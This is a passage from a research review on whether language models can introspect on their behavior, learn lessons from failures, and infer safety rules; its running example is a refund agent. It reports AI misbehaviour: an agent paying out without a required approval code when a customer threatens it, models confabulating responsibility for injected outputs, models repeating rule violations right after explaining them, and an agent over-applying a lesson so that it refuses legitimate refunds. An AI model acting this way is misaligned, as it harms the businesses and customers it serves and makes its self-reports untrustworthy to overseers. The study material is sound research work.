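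The two evaluations of policy breaches are more informative because models differed much more. With the exact questions, the self-estimates correlated 0.11 and 0.22 with behavior, while the general estimates correlated −0.09 and 0.02. The higher correlations don't establish self-knowledge, because other models' answers about themselves did at least as well overall, at 0.24 and 0.21. The models saw only the start of each task, so they may have done badly because a long interaction is hard to predict.

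After the researchers accounted for the average behavior of other models, models' estimates of their own behavior, based on the exact questions, still added a little information (a correlation of 0.12), mainly about bias and giving in to pushback. This could be self-knowledge or just a good reading of the questions. The larger models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', though the study could have missed a small improvement.

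Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training changed that behavior, so their answers partly described how they used to act. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes the properties of a single answer while producing it, but never computes how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. If so, an agent might have some access to what led to a particular refund, but none to how often it gives in to threats.

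### Why studies of single cases disagree

Studies of particular answers have produced conflicting results. Karvonen and colleagues ran the cross-training test on data from their prompt-editing experiments, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether editing a prompt would change a behavior. They trained each model once on 23,944 examples about itself and once on the same number about the other model. Neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the task and saw only the transcript, did about as well as any of the trained models.

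In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had found a large self-advantage with nearly the same two models when the task was to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Mayne and colleagues found a smaller advantage in the swapped-explanation test described earlier, where a predictor reads either a model's own explanation or one by a different model that gave the same answer.

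| Study | What had to be predicted | What the outsider had | Self | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of Llama's short answer | Training on Llama's behavior | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether Llama gives in to "Are you sure?" | Training on Llama's behavior | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | The effect of removing a hint | Training on Qwen's behavior | 83.4% | 58.1% |
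| Karvonen and colleagues | The effect of editing a prompt | Training on the other model's behavior | no advantage | no disadvantage |
| Mayne and colleagues | The answer to a similar question | Its own reasons for the same answer | 30–36% | 28–33% |

Mayne and colleagues report normalized gains. The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points over an outsider's in all five model families, even when the outsider was the stronger model. But the outsiders' explanations were 88% to 95% as useful as the models' own. Without an explanation, predictors were wrong about 30% of the time, so a 3-point advantage is about one more correct prediction in a hundred.

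Mayne and colleagues tested other possible causes of their result. The Gemma 3 models had an advantage of 1.7 points even though they don't write out any reasoning, so a model's advantage can't come only from access to its own written reasoning. The predictors came from different families than both explainers, so the advantage didn't come from predictors being better at reading explanations from models in their own family.

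They did not test an outsider that had studied the model. Each outsider explained its own decision and had no records of the other model's behavior. If GPT-5.2 usually gives more weight to job tenure than Claude does, its explanations will tend to mention tenure and help a reader predict its next answer. An outsider trained on thousands of GPT-5.2's decisions might learn to mention tenure too. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It found that untrained models predicted their own behavior better than other models did on four short, artificial tasks, such as guessing a particular word in their next answer.

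Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains their disagreement with Mayne and colleagues, whose models classified short records with a fixed set of features. Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviors in open-ended conversations, where far more things could cause the behavior. Explanations from untrained models did not help predictors in those cases. Nobody has yet tested this suggestion by running both kinds of task with the same models and controls.

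The disagreement with Li and colleagues is harder to explain because the models were so similar. Karvonen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations but tested neither. A self-advantage may be fragile, appearing in some experiments but not others. Or a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use private information, which would take more examples when the behaviors are more varied.

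The length of the answers could also matter. Li and colleagues asked about a single letter, which a model could simulate internally, while Karvonen and colleagues asked how often a behavior would occur in long replies. This fits the failures Binder and colleagues saw on longer outputs, but answer length doesn't explain why Llama had no advantage at predicting when it would give in to "Are you sure?"

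Karvonen and colleagues checked whether training had made the models' self-knowledge out of date. They trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged, and its predictions didn't improve. However, they reported the cross-training comparison only for behaviors with a fairly definite cause. On a larger set that included vaguer causes, the self-trained models slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.8. A cross-trained model might have done so too, so this isn't evidence of privileged access, but a cross-training comparison on the larger set could reveal some.

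Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a model's advantage in explaining itself can extend to similar models. They trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular directions inside Llama-3.1-8B. The older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. Similar internals seem to have mattered more than being the same model or a stronger one. If this applies to refunds, an earlier version of the agent might explain a failure as well as the agent that caused it.

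*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks in favorable conditions, but is not universal or reliable. The small advantage in Mayne and colleagues' study gives the manager a reason to ask the agent as well as an outsider, but not to prefer the agent's answer when the two disagree. A rerun could test both answers.

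### Noticing an injected thought

A more direct way to test privileged access is to change something inside the model and ask whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this with Claude models. For example, Lindsey obtained a pattern representing "all caps" by recording a model's activations while it read text in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a comparison text. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

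In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and identified injected concepts about 20% of the time when the injection had a suitable strength and location.

Another experiment is closer to asking an agent about something it has done. Lindsey put an unrelated word, "bread," into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended on its earlier internal state as well as the transcript. The experiment also shows that a model can sincerely take responsibility for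 an output that someone else produced.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, that the setting was unnatural, and that the models may have made up other details in their reports. The experiments also didn't directly show that a model represents itself as being in a state ("I am having a thought about bread") before it reports that state.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that noticing an injection requires information from inside the model, but argue that the model may notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell real injections from ordinary trials, but they also mistook many of these prompts for injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did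 little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This is a good reason to doubt that the open models were tracking injections in particular. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because the researchers couldn't test Claude in the same way and because Claude sometimes named the injected concept as well as detecting it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also notice its own state without knowing where it came from. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't rule introspection out.

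They make a stronger objection to another kind of experiment, in which a model sees examples labeled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new ones. A simple program that saw only the input words predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. The model could therefore have learned the original labels from the text rather than from its activations, much as an agent can find the customer's threat by rereading the chat.

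Training may give models an ability to report their own internal signals that they would otherwise lack. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models learned to report certain simple internal signals through a process that depended on those signals. The paper does not settle whether models have privileged access without such training.

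If Lindsey's interpretation is right, an agent might occasionally detect an unusual influence on its decision about a refund. That could help the manager find the cause. But to name the broken rule, the agent would still have to compare the refund with the retailer's instructions, and an outsider could make that comparison equally well. The agent might also miss the most important cause. If it routinely gives in to threats, it would be processing the conversation as it always does, so nothing about its internal state would be unusual.

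If Singh and colleagues are right, even a correct report that something unusual happened wouldn't show whether the cause was the customer's message, a false database entry or the agent's training. The manager would need to know the cause because each one requires a different fix. Rerunning the conversation without the threat, and then with the database entry corrected, would test the first two causes.

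## Do lessons a model draws from failures prevent new ones?

Once the manager has an explanation of the bad refund, they could ask the agent what it learned and add that lesson to its instructions, hoping it handles the next angry customer better. Some agent systems automate this by having the model write a reflection after a failed attempt and adding it to the prompt for later attempts.

A lesson can fail to help for several reasons, and each needs a different repair.

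| Problem | Lesson the agent writes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson is wrong | "Never refund to a gift card." | Refunds $140 to a bank card without a code |
| The lesson is too tied to its episode | "Don't refund this customer's $140 order without a code." | Refunds $180 to another customer without a code |
| The lesson is correct, but the agent doesn't apply it | "Get a code for any refund above $100." | Refunds $140 without a code when a customer threatens to complain |

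The manager can test whether the lesson is the problem by replacing it with the correct rule and rerunning the conversation. If the agent still pays, a better lesson won't prevent the mistake. In the office tasks described earlier, most agents broke the rule even though they had already written it down.

### Principles written from mistakes

Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, tested written lessons with a method called LEAP, short for Learning Principles. It starts with a few solved problems, usually three:

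1. The model attempts each problem 15 times without seeing the solution.
2. The researchers keep the attempts that reached a wrong answer.
3. The model sees each wrong attempt beside the correct solution, explains the error and writes a principle for avoiding it.
4. In one version of the method, the model also condenses its principles into about five.
5. The researchers add the principles and the solved problems to the prompt for every new question.

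The same model does all of this, so no improvement can come from a stronger teacher. The table gives accuracy on two tests. Questions in DROP are about a passage and often require arithmetic, while questions in HotpotQA require combining several facts.

| Test and model | Solved problems only | With all principles | With condensed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.2% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
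| DROP, GPT-4 | 72.1% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| DROP, GPT-4-turbo | 83.4% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| DROP, Gemini Pro | 64.6% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-turbo | 29.1% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 36.4% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4-turbo | 38.1% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini Pro | 28.3% | 23.7% | 25.5% |

GPT-4 gained 7.5 points on DROP and 3.3 on HotpotQA, but most of the other gains were small and some scores fell. On two mathematics tests, the principles raised or lowered scores by less than two points. Condensing the principles had no consistent effect, although a similar step in the hypothesis-search experiments lost some correct rules.

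Some principles were specific, such as the rule for logic puzzles that two "nots" in a row cancel out. Others were close to generic, such as the rule that a model asked what two things have in common should consider all relevant aspects and not just the most obvious one. Each model received its principles as a set, so the scores don't show which kind helped.

Zhang and colleagues also saw two of the problems listed in the first table. They judged Gemini Pro's principles for HotpotQA to be correct but too specific to the examples they came from, which may be why the model's accuracy fell. In preliminary experiments, open-source models wrote useful principles but didn't follow them.

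A lesson may also help without correctly describing the mistake. In the researchers' main illustration, a model calculates the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 as 2, when the answer is −2. The principle it writes is to calculate powers of the base accurately and remember the definition of a logarithm, and it doesn't mention the lost minus sign. With that principle in the prompt, the model correctly answers a different logarithm question it had previously got wrong. The researchers chose this example, so it shows only that this can happen.

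### Wrong answers without explanations

LEAP compared prompts with and without written principles, which leaves open whether a model could learn as much from seeing the mistakes alone. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn more from the mistakes alone.

*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* tested seven models by showing them eight solved mathematics problems in one of three forms: with correct solutions only, with a wrong solution added to each, or with a wrong solution and a rationale explaining its error. GPT-4 wrote the rationales. The models then solved new problems, corrected wrong solutions or judged whether a solution was right. The paper's first version reports that, in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, models did better when the wrong solutions came without rationales than when they came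 with them. The average advantage was 1.9 points for solving problems, 2.2 for correcting solutions and 6.2 for judging them.

Adding wrong solutions also makes the prompt longer, which might help by itself. To check this, the researchers gave models 14 correct solutions, about the same amount of text as eight pairs of wrong and correct ones. Models still did better with the pairs in over 80% of comparisons.

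Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the rationales over-constrain the model, because it fits its answers too closely to the particular explanations in the prompt. In one of their examples, a wrong solution divides the calories in a bag of cookies by the number of bags in a box instead of multiplying, and the rationale describes that error in detail. A model that learns from this may check the next problem for a mistaken division when the error there is different.

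The models could still explain errors when asked. Four people rated 300 explanations of whether a solution was right, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). The average was 1.01 for models that had seen example rationales, 0.98 for those that had seen only pairs of solutions, and 0.68 for those that had seen only correct solutions. So the models that had seen only pairs could work out most of what the rationales contained, although an average near 1 means the explanations were only fair. Similarly, *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models often apply a pattern correctly even when the pattern they state is flawed.

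These results show that better behavior after a failure is weak evidence that a written lesson caused it. They don't directly contradict LEAP's results, because LEAP's model wrote its own principles, which were meant to apply to a whole type of problem, whereas each of GPT-4's rationales explained one mistake.

A retailer could use the same approach by showing the agent two versions of the failed conversation, one in which it pays $140 and one in which it asks for a code. But a correct mathematics solution includes its reasoning, so it already contains much of what a rationale would add, whereas the corrected refund conversation doesn't show whether the agent needed a code because of the amount or because of the gift card. The retailer would also have to include some acceptable refunds, or state the rule.

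### Whether the diagnosis has to be right

Researchers can test whether accurate lessons work better than inaccurate ones only if they know what the correct lessons were. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,821 records of agents failing at six kinds of task, including text adventures, simulated housework, online shopping and planning group trips. Two AI models marked where each agent had gone wrong and why, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most important failures.

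The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B with three questions about each record:

- **Detection:** Could the agent have done better?
- **Localization:** In which steps did it go wrong?
- **Diagnosis:** What kind of mistake was it, and what caused it?

A localization passed if the steps the model named overlapped the true steps by at least 60%, measured as the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in at least one. If the agent went wrong in steps 10 to 19, the answer "12 to 19" would pass with 80%, but "10 to 29" would fail with 50%. A judge model graded the diagnoses.

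Both models answered the detection question correctly about 94% of the time, but got all three questions right for fewer than 30% of the records. Every record contained a failure, so a model that always answered "yes" would presumably have scored 100% on detection. The question about text adventures also included the agent's score and the highest possible score, which nearly revealed the answer.

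Diagnosis caused the largest share of the errors. Even when the researchers supplied the correct steps, GPT-4.1 classified the mistake correctly only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible, since the two AI annotators also often disagreed about the kind of mistake. In the refund case, detection would mean noticing that something went wrong in the chat, localization would mean pointing to the $140 payment, and diagnosis would mean explaining that the agent paid without the required code.

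The records came from several models and agent systems, and people sometimes helped when an agent got stuck. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were therefore often explaining another agent's failure. This let the researchers give both models the same wide range of failures, but it also meant that any privileged access a model has to its own behavior could not have helped much.

#### Measuring whether the agent avoids the mistake

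Huang and colleagues next tested whether agents learned from the records. An agent received the record of one failure, sometimes followed by records of unrelated failures, and could store lessons from them. The researchers then placed it in a new episode just before the point where another agent had made a similar mistake. The failure avoidance rate is the share of these tests in which the agent avoided that mistake.

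An ordinary score can fail to reflect what a system learns from its mistakes. In the text adventures, where progress takes a long series of correct moves, the systems' scores differed by about two points, while the share of mistakes they avoided repeating ranged from 29% to 43%. But agents also avoid mistakes by luck or general ability. A system with no memory of earlier episodes avoided 15% to 58% of the mistakes, depending on the task, so a learning system has to beat that rate. A simple program decides whether the agent repeated a mistake, and it gave the same answer as a person and a judge model in 82% of the cases where those two agreed.

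The researchers looked at mistakes made in a single step, such as repeating an action after a warning, and compared how well the model had understood the earlier failure with whether it avoided a new one.

| The model's account of the earlier failure | Tests | Similar mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Right step and right diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% |
| Right step, wrong diagnosis | 382 | about 21% |
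| Wrong step, or no failure noticed | over 2,500 | 39.6% |

The paper reports a rate of 34.6% for all 745 tests in which the model had found the right step. That group includes the 363 tests with the right diagnosis, so subtracting them gives the middle row. Results were worse when the model found the step but not the cause than when it didn't find the step at all.

Huang and colleagues suggest that locating a mistake gives an agent nothing to act on, and may mislead it, unless it also identifies what the mistake was. The refund agent might correctly identify the $140 payment as the failure but blame the gift card. It would then pay the next customer by bank card, still without a code, and might do so with more confidence because it treats the problem as fixed.

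The table doesn't prove that correct diagnoses prevent mistakes, because some mistakes may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid. The results also combine six tasks with very different avoidance rates, so the low figure in the middle row could partly reflect tasks where the right step is easy to find but the mistake is hard to avoid. A stronger test would give the same agent correct and incorrect lessons about the same failure and compare what it does next.

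Even when models gave a fully correct account of the earlier failure, they repeated the mistake in just over half the tests. In some of these cases, the agent may have stored a worse lesson than the account the model gave when questioned. In others, it may have had the right lesson but not used it.

### Lessons that don't carry over

*BenchTrace* gives an example of a lesson that is too specific to its episode. After failing at a text adventure about a murder, an agent wrote instructions such as to go north from the chief's office and to stay out of the restaurant until it had searched the mayor's home. These may help in the same game but are useless in another. A more general reflection on the same game was to examine any object that a character hands over and to avoid exits that had led to death before.

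Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B agents a lesson from one text adventure and tested them on another. All six learning systems scored lower than the system with no memory, though five of the six avoided the target mistake more often. The system that avoided it most often, 46% of the time, scored lowest, at 17.6% compared with 23.9% without memory. The researchers think the agents applied their lessons too rigidly.

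A refund agent could have the same problem. After one penalty, it might refuse all large refunds, including those with a valid code. It would never repeat the violation, so a manager who counted only violations would think the lesson had worked. Testing it on legitimate refunds as well would show that it was wrongly refusing them.

Agents may also lose lessons as they gain experience. In the text adventures, most systems avoided failure less often when nine unrelated failures came between the lesson and the test. On tests that returned to the same episode, the system that did best at short range fell from 48% to 17%, while a system that selectively combined its memories stayed at about 37%. However, the system without memory also fell, from 23% to 8%. Since it had no lessons to forget, the later tests may have been harder, which would account for part of the decline.

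### Reflections that change nothing

Some reflections have no visible effect on the next attempt. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the price of the ball, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

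The models had to follow several rules, including that each question have a tempting wrong answer and not copy an existing test question. In half the sessions, they invented questions, and in the other half, they looked for suitable existing trick questions. When a question failed, the model explained why and wrote advice for itself, then tried again with that advice in the prompt. The researchers also had it try again without any advice.

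The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But of the 567 new attempts that still failed, 85% failed in the same way as the original. About 75% would have matched if the failures had been drawn at random from the usual mix, so the repetition was only moderately above chance. Still, models often broke a rule again right after explaining how they had broken it. In one case, o4-mini noted that it must not copy existing test questions, then chose one of them, a riddle about lily pads. On its next attempt, it justified using the riddle and chose it again.

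A second attempt can succeed by chance, without any lesson. When inventing questions, the models succeeded 17% of the time at first. Retrying each failed question with the same 17% chance would have raised the total to about 31%, slightly more than the 28% they achieved. When looking for existing questions, they rose from 29% to 60%, whereas retrying with the same chance would have raised the total to only 49%, so something other than luck may have helped. The comparison is rough because the failed questions could have been harder than average.

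Explaining the failure helped more on average than any other kind of advice, but in six of the eight models its advantage over the other methods could have been due to chance. Lists of keywords and step-by-step instructions did no better than trying again without advice. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others. Models also judged the questions, and they agreed only moderately with people.

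Reflection can be even less useful when nothing tells the model that it has failed. In *ReFlect*, Fan Huang (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B stop every three steps to complete a checklist about their work. In 90 of 100 checklists Huang examined, the models gave a stock answer that there were no issues and the work was on track. The checklists changed the answer in only one of 120 runs.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and models to reconsider their answers without new information. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while each of the five main models changed by less than two points. When estimating the ratings that accompanied movie reviews, people improved and all five models got worse. The researchers report the same pattern in GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, so it isn't limited to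 older models.

The refund agent would at least know from its penalty that something was wrong, which a model doesn't learn from rereading its own answer. The agent would still have to work out what the penalty was for, and the models in *BenchTrace* failed most often at that step.

### Asking for the cause

Asking more specific questions may produce better reflections. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning models check their mathematics after reaching an answer. Without special prompting, DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all with formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning.

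The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off its reasoning after that answer and prompted it to identify what had caused the error, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and change its approach. The prompt included examples of how to do this. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69%.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that naming the cause produced it. The prompt combined several requests, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and some answers might have changed on any second attempt. Every case also began with a wrong answer, so a prompt that made the models more likely to change any answer would look just as good here, even if it made many correct answers wrong.

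A manager could test the refund agent more fairly by running it on the same new conversations with no lesson, with its own lesson, and with the correct rule. Some of these conversations should involve refunds that the agent should approve. If the agent's lesson prevents as many violations as the correct rule without blocking legitimate refunds, it is good enough to use. If even the correct rule doesn't help, the manager should look for the pressure or conflicting instruction that makes the agent ignore it.

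Newer models may need less help. Chen and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2, a more recent reasoning model than DeepSeek-R1, monitored its own work more effectively. *BenchTrace* tested only GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, and found that at most 30% of reflections were fully correct. The models that companies were deploying by late 2026 may do better. Researchers would also need a new test of whether those models act on the lessons they get right.

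## Can rules inferred from failures serve as a safety policy?

A lesson stored in one agent's notes affects only that agent. The retailer may want a written rule, drawn from past bad refunds, that governs every agent it runs. It might use the rule to train the agents or block their actions, so a mistake in the rule would do more damage than a mistake in one agent's notes.

### Principles that people wrote

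The usual starting point is a method in which people write the rules in advance. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them to its own answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request meant to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to hack into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random and ask the model to criticize its answer accordingly.
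3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem.
4. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting with other principles, for four revisions in all.
5. The researchers fine-tune a model on the revised answers.

In a later stage, a model uses a principle to pick the less harmful answer from each pair. The researchers train a preference model on these choices, and the scores it gives to answers serve as rewards.

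Criticizing an answer is similar to stating which rule a misbehavior broke, but easier, because the model is given the principle. Even so, the largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. Its revised answers were generally less harmful anyway, and large models did about as well when they rewrote answers without criticizing them first. A model can therefore make an answer less harmful without correctly describing what was wrong with it.

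### Principles that a stronger model writes

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, reversed the order, so that the failures come first and the principles follow from them:

1. A base model answers prompts designed to provoke bad replies.
2. GPT-3.5 flags the replies that are harmful or otherwise poor.
3. GPT-4 reads the flagged replies and their prompts, summarizes what the replies have in common and proposes principles against it.
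4. The base model revises its replies with those principles in its prompt.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base model on the revisions and move on to the next batch.

The researchers tried this on six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. One test asks a model to choose the more harmless of two answers. In the best runs, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 77.6% and Vicuna-7B's from 79.3% to 93.1%. Judging from the scores, this part of the test appears to have only 58 questions, so the gains are nine and eight more correct answers, respectively. The 13-billion-parameter models gained less, and the researchers didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

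Chen and colleagues also report that, with their method, Llama-2-7B scored 81.4% overall, compared with 78.3% for the version Meta had trained on more than a million human judgments. The 81.4% must be an error, because the four category scores it is supposed to combine are 65.5%, 69.5%, 63.9% and 81.4%, which average about 70%. The model's best overall score was 73.8%, below that of Meta's version.

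The principles varied in quality. Vicuna-7B's first batch included a generic instruction to prioritize the safety and well-being of all living beings, and a much later batch included one to double-check its calculations. One text GPT-4 produced for Vicuna-13B was mostly a comment that a message was neutral because it was an internal thought. The researchers didn't test whether the principles could predict new failures, so the improvement may have come from revising the replies under any sensible instruction. GPT-4 was also given only bad replies at this step, and bad replies alone can't show that a principle is too broad.

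The results also don't show that a model can name the rule it broke, since GPT-4 wrote the rules and the Llama and Vicuna models broke them. A retailer that only wants a good rule may not care who writes it. But the method needs a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues expect that model's own safety to limit how safe the trained one can become. *MAC* (2026) instead has several models, acting as specialized agents, propose, criticize and refine rules from a small number of labeled examples. Its test case is tagging personal information.

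### Recovering principles from judgments

Records of which of two answers a person preferred contain acceptable behavior as well as failures. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to compress such records into a short list of principles. They look for the constitution c that achieves:

maximum of agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Here pₒ is the set of original choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices that model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the share of choices that match, and n is the largest number of principles allowed. If the retailer's reviewers had compared pairs of replies to angry customers, the best constitution would be the short list that lets a model reproduce most of their choices. The search has five steps:

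1. **Generate:** A model reads each pair, sees which answer the person chose and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. **Cluster:** Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. **Sample:** It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. **Test:** A model applies each principle to the pairs and records which answer it favors, or that it doesn't apply.
5. **Filter:** The software drops principles that don't help reproduce the choices or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect choices and keeps the top n.

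To test whether the principles contained real information, the researchers reversed a set of human preferences. GPT-4o normally agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the choices it hadn't seen. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles, so a rule that one model can follow may not help another.

Leaving out the testing and filtering steps hurt the results more than any other change. But the 10% cutoff could be dangerous in a safety policy. If only 3% of the retailer's conversations involve refunds above $100, the filter would discard the rule about approval codes. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that ordinary conversations seldom involve the situations where safety matters most, so principles inferred from them will underemphasize safety.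 The paper adds principles from people's general statements about how AI should behave.

### Why different principles fit the same judgments

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that the people who made the choices may have used none of them. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't speak the user's language and asks for English. The annotator preferred a longer reply that names the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context.

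The principle "Prefer the more detailed answer" would reproduce that choice, but the annotator's written explanation was that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive. A principle about detail and one about tone would lead to different choices between a short, friendly reply and a long, rude one. Bell and colleagues therefore infer principles from people's stated reasons as well as their choices. This should help, although the shoppers in the stocking survey gave reasons that had little to do with their choices.

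*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares the original search with a version that rewrites weak principles using cases where they succeed and fail. The new principles were quite different from the old ones, being more varied and applying to more cases, but a model that followed them reproduced only slightly more of people's choices overall (65.5%, compared with 64.5%).

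A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. Suppose the retailer's list contains "check large refunds," "resolve complaints quickly" and "keep customers satisfied." An angry customer wants a $140 refund, and the agent can ask for a code or pay. A majority vote among the principles favors paying, while a judge that puts financial checks first would ask for the code, and both decisions follow the list.

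Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, the answer was chosen by majority vote across the principles. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, or 78% with the improved principles. Models also differed in how they interpreted individual principles. When two models thought a principle applied, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favored, compared with about 81% when the same model judged twice.

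When the principles are vague, a judge model can fill the gaps with its own preferences. It may then reproduce people's choices well for reasons that aren't among the principles. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a constitution together with the model that applies it. The retailer could give its rule to two different judges and look at the refunds they disagree on, because the rule doesn't settle those cases.

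### How specific a principle should be

Vague principles can still work well in training. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested them on five troubling tendencies in what models say, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. One preference model learned from principles written for each tendency, and another learned from nine differently worded principles for choosing the answer that was better for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, both learned from the same questions and answers, so only the principles differed.

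The general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones for several of the tendencies. They did worst with claims to a personal identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this tendency is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. On ordinary harmful answers, the general principles did better than the specific ones. A version trained on a broader set of questions also beat a preference model trained on human judgments of harm.

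A large model probably needs little explanation of what is bad for humanity because it has already learned much of what people consider harmful. In support of this idea, general principles were effective against the five tendencies only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. Kundu and colleagues also see a potentially huge problem in leaving the interpretation to the model, since that interpretation will depend on the culture and period its training text came from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of such methods, adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before the model is deployed.

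A vague rule can guide training well and still fail to explain what a model did wrong. "Act in the retailer's interest" might make an agent more careful with large refunds if it already knows that shops often require approval for them. But the agent couldn't infer the $100 limit from that rule, because the retailer chose the number. The rule is therefore too generic to explain why a refund over the limit was wrong.

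More recent work supports greater detail for some purposes. *C3AI* (2025) found that models followed specific prohibitions, such as avoiding harmful content, more easily than abstract positive principles, such as benefiting humanity. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives a model a definition of harassment of more than 300 lines. Each rule in it settles a borderline case that annotators would otherwise decide by their own views.

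But a list of borderline cases covers only those someone has thought of. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a model trained to use judgment should, in principle, handle new circumstances better than one that relies on rules. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to apply whatever principles an operator supplies by checking its draft against each one and revising it. The retailer could then raise its limit to $150 without retraining the agent, though someone would still have to supply the right principles.

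### Formal rules and automatic checks

All of these systems state their rules in ordinary language, so a model has to decide what they mean. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, instead infer rules that a computer program can apply. VEPA is a guardrail, a separate system that inspects an agent's actions and allows or refuses them. It learns in rounds:

1. **Record the action.** A language model converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of action, the recipient and whether the agent had authorization.
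2. **Apply the current rules.** Each rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision to allow or refuse. One might refuse to send confidential data to anyone outside the company.
3. **Collect feedback.** After a batch of actions, the system receives the correct decision for some of them, usually half. It separates the cases its rules got wrong or didn't cover from those they got right.
4. **Propose changes.** A language model reads both groups and suggests edits, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
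5. **Check the proposal.** A program rejects invalid or conflicting rules and returns an example of the problem for the model's next attempt.
6. **Score what remains.** Each surviving set of rules gets one score for repairing failures and another for preserving correct decisions. After up to 30 proposals, VEPA selects the set whose lower score is highest. It would prefer scores of 0.75 and 0.80 to scores of 0.90 and 0.60.
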